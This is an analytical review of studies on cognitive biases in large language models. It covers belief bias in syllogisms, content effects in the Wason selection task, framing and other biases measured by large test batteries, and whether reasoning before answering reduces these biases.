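*A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi, 2024) found the same reluctance in open models from the Pythia, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, which are also out of date. Before instruction tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 recognized fewer than 1% of the cases in which nothing followed. Its mistakes fit the atmosphere effect, an old theory in psychology that people prefer a conclusion that resembles the premises in form. If one premise contains "some", for example, they tend to choose a conclusion that contains "some". The theory predicted 83% of the model's mistakes on problems where nothing followed and 63% on the rest.

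Believability also seemed to matter. On problems with a valid conclusion, the same model was right 71% of the time when the conclusion was believable and 53% when it wasn't. The instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter version showed no such drop, scoring 54% on believable conclusions and 57% on unbelievable ones.

The 18-point drop is only moderate evidence of belief bias. Only the unbelievable problems had false premises, so the model may have been reacting to the premises instead of the conclusion. Bertolazzi and colleagues also didn't write unbelievable versions of the problems where nothing follows from the premises, even though belief influenced participants in the 1983 study most when the arguments were invalid.

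### Misreading or bad reasoning, in English and Japanese

*Exploring Reasoning Biases in Large Language Models Through Syllogism* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2024) tested whether two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, get syllogisms wrong because they misread the premises, as some psychologists had suspected of people. The researchers asked each model to translate 90 syllogisms into logical notation, explain its reasoning and then answer. GPT-4 translated 87 of the English problems correctly but answered only 75 correctly. At least 12 of its 15 wrong answers came after a correct translation, so it struggled mainly with the reasoning.

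This is also one of the few studies to look at languages other than English. Its problems come from NeuBAROCO, a dataset the researchers adapted from a Japanese reasoning test. *Evaluating Large Language Models with NeuBAROCO* (2023) describes how psychologists had used that test in research on twins. The larger of the dataset's two parts has 790 problems in both English and Japanese. For each problem, the model has to say whether the conclusion follows from the premises, contradicts them or does neither.

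| Model and language | Everything agrees with common sense | Something contradicts common sense |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, English | 76% | 62% |
| GPT-4, Japanese | 77% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5, English | 56% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5, Japanese | 48% | 29% |

The drop is nearly the same in both languages, about 15 points for GPT-4 and 20 for GPT-3.5. This suggests the effect isn't limited to English, although two models and two languages are a small sample.

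These drops differ from congruence gaps because the dataset's labels depend on whether the statements are plausible, regardless of whether the argument is valid. An invalid argument with an absurd conclusion counts as contradicting common sense, even though someone who relied entirely on belief would correctly judge it invalid. The drops therefore measure trouble with strange content in general, which includes belief bias and possibly other effects.

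Results on the smaller part of the dataset are less consistent. It has 80 multiple-choice problems, which Ozeki and colleagues also gave to Llama 2 and Swallow, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on Japanese. All six models did worse on strange content in English, but the Japanese results showed no clear pattern. Only 20 of the problems contradict common sense, so each one counts for 5 percentage points of a model's score on them. The strange and ordinary problems may also differ in difficulty, because the 440 people who had taken the original test did better on the strange ones (60% right) than on the ordinary ones (51%).

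### Fourteen models on the same syllogisms

Poddar and colleagues tested 14 newer models, all from 2025 or earlier. They ran their 160 syllogisms on each model with four prompt styles and three temperature settings, which produced 26,880 results. On average, the models judged validity correctly 82% of the time and had a congruence gap of 10.8 points. The gap was 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B and less than 2 points for each of the four most accurate models. Two models had negative gaps.

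Much of the average comes from the uneven groups that result from counting nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. They raise the gap of a model that tends to reject arguments and lower the gap of one that tends to accept them. The published figures are detailed enough for a rough correction. Let $R$ be the share of valid arguments that a model accepts and $S$ the share of invalid arguments that it rejects. If these shares don't depend on the conclusion's believability, the numbers of problems of each kind give

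$$\text{gap} = \left(\frac{18R + 64S}{82} - \frac{58R + 20S}{78}\right) \approx 0.52\,(S - R)$$

Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of valid arguments and rejected 98% of invalid ones. Its gap was 47 points, but it would have been about 43 without any belief bias, so belief bias can account for only about 4 points. The table gives the same calculation for all 14 models.

| Model | Accuracy | Valid arguments accepted | Reported gap | Gap expected without belief bias | Remainder |
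|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2% | 16.2% | 46.9 | 42.9 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | 46.7% | 31.6 | 23.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 72.7% | 42.8% | 28.0 | 29.8 | −1.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.9% | 41.9% | 20.8 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3% | 50.7% | 12.9 | 13.6 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 88.9% | 86.5% | 12.5 | 2.4 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8% | 91.6% | 7.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
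| Kimi-K2 | 96.0% | 94.5% | 7.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99.0% | 97.8% | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3% | 98.6% | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 99.1% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5% | 99.0% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct | 79.4% | 88.9% | −7.9 | −9.5 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4% | 93.1% | −13.7 | −24.7 | 11.0 |

The average remainder is about 4 points, well under half of the reported 10.8. It corresponds to accepting believable conclusions 5 or 6 points more often than the others. The order of the models also changes. Gemma 3 27B has the largest remainder, although its reported gap is the most negative and looks like reversed belief bias. It accepted most arguments of every kind, and the uneven grouping turned this into a negative score.

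The remainder probably understates belief bias, because it compares 38 believable conclusions with a group of 122, of which only 42 are unbelievable and the other 80 are nonsense. If models treat nonsense as somewhere between believable and unbelievable, the difference between those two extremes is larger than the remainder.

None of this affects the result for the strongest models, which made too few errors for the grouping to matter. They were also consistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same answer to all four versions of a syllogism 99% of the time, compared with 52% for Llama 3.1 8B. Size alone doesn't explain the difference between strong and weak models, since GPT-OSS-20B has less than a third as many parameters as Llama 3.3 70B.

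Poddar and colleagues also conclude that the best models struggle to judge plausibility, but their data don't support this. They rescored the same answers by whether "correct" and "incorrect" matched the believability of the conclusion, and the best models scored about 52%. But the prompt asked only about validity. A perfect logician would match the believability labels on 82 of the 160 problems, or 51%, so a model that judged validity well would score about the same whether or not it could judge plausibility.

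### The Wason selection task

In the 1960s, the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle that tests how people check a rule. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Participants pick the cards they must turn over to see whether the rule is true.

The answer is D and 7. A D with any number but 3 on the back would break the rule, and so would a 7 with a D on the back. Turning over the 3 is pointless, because the rule allows any letter on its back. Most people choose the D, but they choose the 3 much more often than the 7. In many experiments, fewer than 10% get the whole answer right.

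People do much better when the same puzzle is about a familiar rule. If the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, many more people see that they must check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. This is a content effect, since the logic is the same in both puzzles. It isn't belief bias in the strict sense, because people aren't given a conclusion whose believability could sway them.

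Lampinen and colleagues wrote twelve realistic rules (for example, skydivers must have a parachute) and twelve arbitrary ones (for example, cards with a French word must have a positive number). Participants had to choose exactly two of four cards, so a random guess would be right one time in six, and most people did no better. The regression results imply that the slowest 15% or so of participants got about 38% of realistic rules and 16% of arbitrary ones right, while the rest got about 12% and 8%.

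The models generally did better than people, and like people they did better on realistic rules. The advantage of realistic rules was statistically significant for Chinchilla, PaLM 2-L and GPT-3.5 and borderline for the other two models. Accuracy depended heavily on the scoring method. When scored by raw probabilities, PaLM 2-L got more than 75% right on every type of rule, though it still did best on the realistic ones. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), the published version of the study, also stresses that people and models made different mistakes. People most often chose the two cards that the rule mentions, and the models did so less often.

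Another experiment helps explain why realistic rules are easier. The researchers mixed up the halves of realistic rules to get combinations such as "if they are doctors, then they must have a parachute". The models still did well above chance on these, but they fell close to chance when a rule directly contradicted expectations, for example by requiring skydivers to have a wetsuit instead of a parachute. Familiar subject matter seems to help even when the rule makes little sense, while contradicting expectations lowers accuracy. This drop in accuracy is the closest thing to belief bias in the Wason results.

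### Confirming a rule or matching its words

Wason thought people chose the 3 because they wanted to confirm the rule. Later psychologists suggested that people pick the cards the rule mentions, which is called matching bias. The two explanations predict the same choices in the original puzzle, but different choices when the rule contains "not". *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) used such rules to test language models. The table shows what each explanation predicts for cards that show 7, 8, D and d.

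| Rule | Right answer | Confirmation bias | Matching bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the number is odd, the letter is uppercase. | 7 and d | 7 and D | 7 and D |
| If the number is odd, the letter is not uppercase. | 7 and D | 7 and d | 7 and D |

With the second rule, someone who ignores "not" and picks the cards named in the rule gets the right answer by accident.

The researchers gave nine open models 160 such puzzles. Half used arbitrary rules like these, and half used rules about duties, such as "a nurse must wear gloves if blood is spilled." An answer counted as correct only if the model chose both of the right cards and no others.

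Every model did better on duty rules than on arbitrary ones. When the prompt included no examples or request to reason, the advantage ranged from 5 percentage points for Gemma 3 4B to 45 for Qwen3 14B. Even the best models made many errors on arbitrary rules. GPT-OSS-120B solved 100% of the duty puzzles but only 70% of the arbitrary ones, and Qwen3 32B solved 99% and 60%.

The models may have done better on the duty rules in this study because those rules were more familiar. They make practical sense, while the arbitrary rules pair unrelated things. The task also differs slightly, because the reader looks for someone who might be breaking a duty rule but checks whether an arbitrary rule is false. The result therefore doesn't show that models have a special ability to reason about duties. To isolate the effect of duties, a researcher would need sensible rules that don't involve them, such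 as "if the kettle is on, the water is hot".

On the duty rules, the models' errors fit matching bias better than confirmation bias. In the clearest case, GPT-OSS-20B wrongly chose the confirming card 52.5% of the time when the rule mentioned what was on it, but only 7.5% of the time when the rule didn't. Confirmation bias would have produced about the same rate in both cases.

Matching bias doesn't explain the four reasoning models' errors on the arbitrary rules, because they chose the confirming card more often when the rule did not mention what was on it. GPT-OSS-120B chose it 25% of the time in those cases and 5% of the time when the rule did mention it. Abe and colleagues note this exception but give it little weight because the models seldom chose those cards. I think it deserves more attention, since it affected a quarter to a third of the relevant puzzles. These models may have made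 a different kind of mistake, perhaps losing track of what "not" applied to.

### Duties, possibilities and new evidence

Content effects also appear in arguments about what people must or may do. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared such arguments with ones about what is certain or possible. They filled each logical pattern with ordinary content ("it is not obligatory to eat breakfast"), content that contradicts common sense ("it is not obligatory to care for your children") and nonsense words. Models showed content effects in both kinds and weren't reliably better at reasoning about duties, which fits the suspicion that familiarity explains much of the advantage in the Wason puzzles.

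Even the best models were inconsistent about some basic inferences. If answering a question is obligatory, it must also be permitted, so if answering isn't permitted, it can't be obligatory. These two statements are equivalent, but models often failed to treat them alike. Negation caused particular trouble on the syllogisms in this study, and it affected accuracy more than the argument's validity did.

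Some of the inconsistency may come from ordinary English usage. In one example from the dataset, the expected answer is that "you must take care of your health" implies "you can choose to take care of your health". But "can choose to" normally implies that a person is also free not to, and a model may reject the inference because of this usual meaning.

Newer models also have trouble giving up a conclusion when the evidence changes. *DERELAB* (2026) tests reasoning with rules that have exceptions, where a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. It reports a significant bias toward the earlier conclusion in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. One apparent exception, involving a model from Google's Gemma 4 family, was due to the order of the questions. This bias differs from the one in syllogisms because the earlier conclusion comes from the problem itself, not necessarily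 from the model's knowledge of the world, but in both cases a prior belief overrides what follows from the information given.

### How much depends on difficulty

Belief bias was large in earlier and smaller models, but close to zero on plain syllogisms in the strongest models of 2025. Newer frontier models are likely to do at least as well on problems this simple. The near-zero result is solid, but it follows almost automatically from high accuracy. If a test has equal numbers of congruent and incongruent problems, a model that is right 99.5% of the time can't have an accuracy gap of more than 1 point between the two types, even if all its errors are on one of them.

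A test on which a model makes almost no mistakes can't show how the model would behave on harder logic. GPT-OSS-20B had a gap of only 0.8 points on Poddar and colleagues' syllogisms. On the Wason puzzles, where it made many more errors, it got 67.5% of the duty rules right but only 40% of the arbitrary ones. Together, these results show that a model can solve syllogisms almost perfectly whatever they are about and still depend heavily on content when the logic gets harder. They don't prove that the model has a hidden belief bias, because the two tests measure different content effects.

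## Surveys that test many biases at once

Some researchers run a battery, a fixed set of tests for many biases, on many models. Others review what earlier studies reported. Both approaches cover more biases but examine each in less depth.

A battery of tests gives every model the same prompts and scores their answers the same way, so scores for different models are comparable. But researchers usually design only one test per bias, and a flaw in that test affects every score for that bias. A literature review covers many test designs, and agreement among them is better evidence than the result of any one test. However, flaws in the studies carry over to the review, which often doesn't cover the newest models. Studies that find no bias may also be less likely to be published.

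The three large batteries below do not test belief bias, so they add evidence mainly on framing and on how typical framing is of biases in general.

### Thirty biases in twenty models

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, started from an infographic of 188 cognitive biases. They counted how many management publications mention each one and kept the 30 most discussed, replacing a few that had no usable test or duplicated another. The 30 are therefore not a random sample of human biases.

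Each test has a control prompt and a treatment prompt, which differ in one feature that should trigger the bias. For each bias, the researchers wrote a pair of templates with gaps to fill in. One pair tests anchoring, the tendency to make estimates too close to a number mentioned beforehand. In the control template, a manager has to allocate a resource and picks a level from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment template first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than a certain percentage.

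GPT-4o filled the gaps in the templates, using 200 short scenarios that each combine an industry, a management job and a decision. In one test, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company sets a budget for promoting a new service on social media, and the anchor is 87%. Gaps shared by both templates received the same text, so only the anchoring question differs. Five versions of each combination of scenario and bias give 200 × 30 × 5 = 30,000 tests, or 1,000 per bias. Running them on 20 models cost less than 800 dollars.

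Each model answered the two prompts separately at temperature 0. It could reason freely before choosing, and a second request then extracted its choice. Half of the tests listed the options in reverse order. The score for one test is

$$m = k \cdot \frac{|a_1 - y_1| - |a_2 - y_2|}{\max(|a_1 - y_1|,\ |a_2 - y_2|)}$$

where $a_1$ is the control answer, $a_2$ is the treatment answer, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are reference points on the scale. The factor $k$ is +1 or −1 and is set so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction. In most tests the reference points are zero, which simplifies the score to

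$$m = k \cdot \frac{a_1 - a_2}{\max(a_1, a_2)}$$

The denominator makes the score depend on where the answers fall on the scale. A two-point drop scores 0.29 if it goes from 7 to 5, 0.40 from 5 to 3, and 0.67 from 3 to 1. Kraishan, who later reused 30 of these items to study reasoning, divided by the length of the scale instead, which gives all three drops the same score.

Malberg and colleagues also included a program that chose options at random. Its scores for the biases averaged close to zero because positive and negative scores cancel. But the researchers compared the models' overall bias by the average size of their scores, ignoring the sign. On that measure the random program scored 0.54, while the 20 models scored between 0.32 and 0.41. Since random choice scored higher than every model, the measure partly reflects inconsistency, so it's weak support for the claim that the Gemini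 models were among the least biased.

### What the framing item measures

The framing test in this battery is attribute framing. The model reads a description that includes a percentage and rates the thing described on a 7-point scale. The control prompt gives a positive measure with value $v$, and the treatment prompt gives the opposite measure with value $1 - v$. For instance, a manager might rate a supplier described as delivering 90% of its orders on time or 10% of them late. The test involves no gamble, so the results are evidence about the effect seen with lean and fat beef, not about the disease problem.

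The average framing score was 0.41, among the four highest of the 30 biases. A rating that falls from 5 under positive wording to 3 under negative wording would score about the same. Scores were unusually uniform across models, with nearly all between 0.35 and about 0.55. The clearest exception was Llama 3.2 1B, at 0.10, but that model failed to choose any option in a third of all its tests. In-group bias, the tendency to favor members of one's own group, had the same average but ranged from 0.00 for GPT-4o to 0.85 for Llama 3.1 8B.

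These scores are out of date, since all 20 models date from January to September 2024 and none was a reasoning model. The defense based on leaked information applies here too.

### Whether the other items measure their biases

Malberg and colleagues checked 300 tests by hand and found flaws in only three. This is good evidence that GPT-4o filled in the templates properly, but it doesn't show that the templates measure the biases they are named after.

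The highest average, 0.54, was for information bias, the tendency to seek information that could not change a decision. In the human experiments behind this test, people chose medical tests whose results couldn't affect the treatment. In the version for models, the control prompt asks how confident the model is in a plan, and the treatment prompt asks whether it needs more information. This design doesn't ensure that the extra information is useless, so a sensible manager who was fairly confident but still wanted more data would score as biased.

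The loss-aversion item has a mathematical problem. The model chooses between a certain gain of $a$ and a coin flip that either gains $\lambda a$ or loses $a$, with $\lambda$ greater than 2. Malberg and colleagues describe the coin flip as more profitable on average. Its average is

$$\frac{\lambda a - a}{2} = \frac{(\lambda - 1)\,a}{2}$$

which is greater than $a$ only if $\lambda$ is greater than 3. At $\lambda = 2.5$, the coin flip is worth $0.75a$, so the certain gain is the better choice for anyone who wants the highest expected payoff, yet choosing it counts as loss aversion. Even with a larger $\lambda$, a preference for the certain gain could be ordinary caution about risk.

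Even a large, carefully generated test battery can contain items like these, because a mistake in a template appears in every version of it.

### Eight biases in 45 models

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested fewer biases on more models. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 templates by hand and filled each one in 25 ways without using a language model. They wrote each result at five levels of detail, for a total of 27,500 prompts. They ran 20 models at several temperatures and 25 at a single temperature, which produced almost 2.9 million responses. Those responses still come from only 220 basic situations, 30 of them about framing.

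Software classified each response as biased, unbiased or unrelated by searching the text for the answer options and for positive or negative words near them. Averaged over the eight biases, the share of biased responses ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5 0.5B. The five models that exceeded 50% all have 1.5 billion parameters or fewer.

These percentages have no baseline. Each situation appears only with the feature that should trigger the bias, so the results don't show how often the model would have given the same answer without that feature. A model that picks randomly between a biased and an unbiased option will look biased half the time. *CogBias* (2026), a newer battery with 11 categories of bias, pairs each prompt that contains a trigger with one that doesn't, and uses only tasks with a computable correct answer. This design can separate mistakes caused by the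 trigger from mistakes the model would make anyway.

Some of the "biased" answers are also reasonable. In Knipper and colleagues' example of representativeness bias (judging likelihood by resemblance to a stereotype), one of two people is an electrician and the other is a therapist. One wears overalls and boots, and the other wears dress pants and a shirt. Picking the person in dress pants as the therapist counts as biased, on the grounds that both people are equally likely to be the therapist. But electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, and the clothes are the only evidence, so a careful reasoner would use them. This may be one reason that even GPT-4.1 gave the "biased" answer to 47% of the representativeness prompts.

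The framing example is sounder. A patient chooses between two equally qualified surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and the other with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon is better, because an 11% mortality rate means that 89% of patients survive. A model that picks the second was either influenced by the positive wording or failed to convert the mortality rate to a survival rate. The table shows the share of biased answers for some of the models.

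| Model | Biased answers, framing | Biased answers, average of eight biases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 86.8% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 63.5% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 44.2% | 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 39.8% | 30.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.5% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 13.5% | 22.0% |
| o4-mini | 5.9% | 17.8% |

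The models differ more on framing than in their average scores across biases. Reasoning models did especially well on framing for their size, and Knipper and colleagues saw no comparable advantage on the other biases. This makes sense if the task mainly requires converting a death rate into a survival rate, which is easier to work out in writing than to do in a single step.

Larger models generally gave fewer biased answers, but the improvement leveled off at around 32 billion parameters. Knipper and colleagues write that models above this size can reduce bias by up to 39.5%. That figure is exactly the difference between 57.3% and 17.8%, the averages of the most and least biased models, which differ in much more than size. One is a tiny open model, and the other is a reasoning model from another company, which has not published the model's size. Within the Qwen2.5 family, going from 32 to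 72 billion parameters made no difference to the average.

More detailed prompts modestly reduced the average share of biased answers, from 39.0% at the lowest level of detail to 34.5% at the highest. For framing, the share fell from 52.7% to 45.1%. The largest drop was for availability bias (judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind), from 27.8% to as little as 12.9%. Overattribution, the habit of explaining behavior by character instead of circumstances, became more common. The paper's summary puts the increase at up to 8.8%, but the published scores rose from 33.3% to 47.7%, or 14 points. The more detailed prompts also ask for objective and accurate answers, so the gains aren't due to added facts alone.

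### Preferences and beliefs

A model may be good at avoiding one type of bias and bad at avoiding another, which an overall average would not show. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) therefore separated six questions about preferences from ten about beliefs. Preference questions are about what someone would choose, and rational answers are those that follow expected utility theory, which requires choices to depend on final outcomes. Belief questions are about what is true or how likely something is, and the standard for a rational answer is usually probability theory.

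One of the preference questions comes from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper and has two scenarios:

- Someone has received 1,000 dollars and chooses between a certain gain of 500 and a 50% chance of gaining another 1,000.
- Someone has received 2,000 dollars and chooses between a certain loss of 500 and a 50% chance of losing 1,000.

In both scenarios, the certain option leaves a person with 1,500 dollars, and the gamble leaves them with either 1,000 or 2,000 with equal probability. Most people take the certain gain but gamble to avoid the certain loss. The disease problem shows the same pattern with lives instead of money, so this question also tests risky-choice framing, although Bini and colleagues list it under "diminishing sensitivity".

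The gambler's fallacy is a bias in beliefs. After a fair coin has landed on heads several times, many people think tails is more likely on the next flip. The probability of tails is still 50%, regardless of people's preferences.

Bini and colleagues tested 12 models released between 2022 and 2024: a large advanced model, a smaller version and an older one from each of four families (GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama). Every model answered each question 100 times at temperature 0.5. The researchers classified each answer as rational, human-like (irrational in the way most people are) or neither. For the four large advanced models, the next table shows the number of questions on which each type of answer had a clear majority.

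| Model | Preference questions, mostly human-like (of 6) | Preference questions, mostly rational (of 6) | Belief questions, mostly rational (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 2 | 5 |

On the money question, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro reversed their choice between two equivalent scenarios, as people tend to, in all 100 runs. Llama 3 70B gave the rational response in all 100. Both scenarios were in the same prompt, with an instruction to treat them separately. All four models avoided the gambler's fallacy every time.

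On preference questions, the large advanced models were about 23 percentage points less likely than the older models to answer rationally, and 27 points more likely to answer as people do. On belief questions, they were 41 points more likely to answer rationally. Large models differed from smaller ones in a similar way, with rational answers 33 points less common on preference questions and 24 points more common on belief questions. Human-like answers to preference questions also increased with size, but not by a statistically significant amount.

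Bini and colleagues checked the pattern with tasks closer to real financial decisions. In one, a model looked at a chart of 40 past values and forecast the next ones. The values followed

$$x_t = \mu + \rho\, x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\mu$ is a constant, $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock and $\rho$ is the persistence, or how much of one value carries over to the next. If $\rho$ is 0.2, a value 10 points above average should lead to a forecast 2 points above average. People tend to forecast as if $\rho$ were higher than it is. The smaller models made the same mistake, while GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to the true persistence when they forecast one step ahead.

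But the same three large models overestimated persistence when they forecast five steps ahead. They also overestimated it one step ahead if the prompt gave the form of the equation, although this information doesn't make people's forecasts worse. So their beliefs were less reliably rational on this longer task than on short textbook questions.

In another task, models saw price charts of 1,000 stocks and decided how much to invest in each. The larger models relied more than the smaller ones on how visually striking the past price movements were, a tendency also seen in people. This fits the result for preference questions.

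The preference result is limited evidence for a general trend as models advance. It rests on six questions and two generations of models. The comparison by size counts GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, although GPT-4o is newer and scores slightly higher on a standard knowledge test. The scoring of the money question is also too strict. It counts an answer as rational only if it chooses the certain option in both scenarios, but someone who gambles both times is just as consistent, and expected utility theory allows a preference for risk.

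The distinction between problems with a right answer and problems without one helps explain why the batteries seem to disagree about framing. More capable models did better on Knipper and colleagues' surgeon problem, which has a right answer, but not on the money question, which has none. This matches the earlier framing results. Syllogisms also have right answers, and the strongest models show near-zero belief bias on plain syllogisms, as one would expect from the distinction.

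### Other batteries and reviews

*Cognitive Bias in High-Stakes Decision-Making with LLMs* (Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced BiasBuster, an early framework for both testing and reducing cognitive biases. It covers five biases, all in student admissions. Malberg and colleagues built their larger set partly to overcome this limit, and its items are less repetitive than BiasBuster's by several measures of textual similarity.

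*MindScope* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested the most biases of these surveys, 72 taken from Wikipedia. GPT-4 helped write 5,170 open-ended questions about them, which experts then reviewed. GPT-4 also judged whether the answers of 12 models were biased, and agreed with human judges 88% of the time on a sample. GPT-4 showed the fewest biases of the 12 models but had a pronounced framing effect. Because GPT-4 helped write the questions and graded its own answers, its low total is less convincing than its framing result.

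MindScope's main addition was scripted dialogues in which one character, played by a language model, tries to bring out a bias in the model under test. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed almost no sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it) when they answered single questions, but clearly showed it in the dialogues. Single questions may therefore miss biases that matter in long conversations. But the dialogues also add social pressure, so some of the change could come from the models complying with another speaker.

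In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024) reviewed about 30 studies and tested two debiasing prompts of their own. Their table lists which of nearly 40 biases each study covered, and the coverage is uneven. Many studies covered order bias (the preference for an option because of its position), several covered framing, and only one covered belief bias. The table does not show how large the effects were or how often a test found no effect.

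### Do most models show most biases?

Reviews often say that current models show a wide range of human biases. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that studies "consistently find" biases superficially similar to people's, such as anchoring, framing and the conjunction fallacy. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) goes further and calls cognitive biases fundamental failures, rooted in how developers build and train the models. Some of the claims these reviews group together have much stronger evidence than others.

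The weakest claim is that every model shows some bias. All three large batteries support it for the models tested, but a model with only one bias out of 30 would satisfy it. Malberg and colleagues support a slightly different claim, that each of their 30 biases appeared in at least some of their 20 models.

Malberg and colleagues tested 30 of more than 180 known cognitive biases. They conclude that most biases known in humans are present in most models, but their data can't support a claim about the biases they didn't test. Even among the 30, the number a model shows depends on how large a score must be to count as a bias. GPT-4o scored above 0.1 in the human direction on 18 biases, within 0.1 of zero on nine, and below −0.1 on three. With a cutoff of 0.3, it showed 11 of the 30.

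Bini and colleagues' results count against the strong claim. Their 16 questions cover 14 biases, because three of the questions test neglect of sample size. GPT-4 gave mostly human-like answers to four questions, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro to five each, and Llama 3 70B to eight, so only Llama 3 70B showed as many as half of the biases. All four models also avoided the conjunction fallacy (judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone) in every run, although *Large Language Model Psychometrics* gives it as an example of a consistent finding. The models may have seen the answers to famous questions like this one in training, so these counts could be too low.

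Knipper and colleagues' data can't settle the matter without a baseline, but they show how much the results depend on which models are sampled. The sample ranges from models with half a billion parameters to some of the best of early 2025. Claims about "most models" in this sample are largely about small open models, which few people would ask for advice about a surgeon.

The evidence for the framing effect is stronger than the evidence for biases in general. The effect appeared in nearly all the models Malberg and colleagues tested and in three of the four large models given Bini and colleagues' money question. In MindScope, it stood out in GPT-4, which showed few other biases.

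The evidence is also old by the standards of the field. The newest models Bini and colleagues tested are from 2024. Malberg and colleagues tested only models from 2024, and Knipper and colleagues tested none from later than spring 2025. The evidence on more recent models comes from studies of one bias at a time. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still change their advice with the wording. No large survey has yet shown whether the many other biases found in 2024 models have persisted, shrunk or disappeared.

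## Whether reasoning before answering removes the biases

If chains of thought work like System 2, a model that reasons before answering should be less biased than one that answers immediately, and longer reasoning should reduce the bias further. Some researchers test this by comparing reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. Others switch a single model's reasoning on or off, or vary how much it reasons. The second method is the better test because two models usually differ in other ways too.

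The way models generate text is a reason to expect that reasoning before answering will affect the biases. A model produces each token in one pass through its network, so a direct answer leaves little room for intermediate results. When the model writes out its steps, each new token can draw on everything written so far.

### Trick questions

In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski ran an early test, which they later extended to GPT-4. They prepared 150 problems modeled on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people check their first impulse. In one problem, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, but the tempting answer is 40 cents, which would bring the total to $1.80.

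GPT-3 usually gave the tempting answer, and did so more often than people, while GPT-4 almost never did. Most of GPT-4's answers included a chain of thought, so reasoning was an obvious explanation for the improvement. To test this explanation, Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-3 to solve the problems with algebra and told GPT-4 to give the shortest possible answer without explaining.

| Who answered | Correct | Tempting answer | Other errors |
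|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3, answering as usual | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| GPT-3, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| GPT-4, answering as usual | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| GPT-4, told not to explain | 88% | 10% | 2% |

When GPT-3 reasoned in writing before answering, it gave the tempting wrong answer less, but often gave a different wrong answer instead. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and GPT-4 both did about as well without written reasoning as with it.

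Familiarity with similar problems may explain more of the improvement. GPT-3's accuracy on problems about doubling, such as when a cave will be half full of bats, rose from 12% to 92% when the prompt included seven solved examples. GPT-4's training data may have included many such problems. This explanation works less well for another set of questions, each of which contains a different false assumption, such as that whales have gills. GPT-4 got 88% of these right without a chain of thought, compared with 18% for GPT-3.

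These problems test neither framing nor belief bias, but the result is a reason for caution in studies of both. A reasoning model may show little bias because of something it learned in training, even if its written reasoning contributes nothing.

### Choices between gambles

The strongest evidence in favor of reasoning comes from Ge and colleagues, who gave the same choices to 20 models and 360 people in the United States. All the choices came from three pairs of gambles:

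| Pair | Option A | Option B | Average payoff (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.0 / 32.6 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 / 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.7 / 0.8 |

Each pair also had a version in which the amounts were losses. Someone who only wants the highest average payoff picks A, A and B for gains, and B, B and A for losses.

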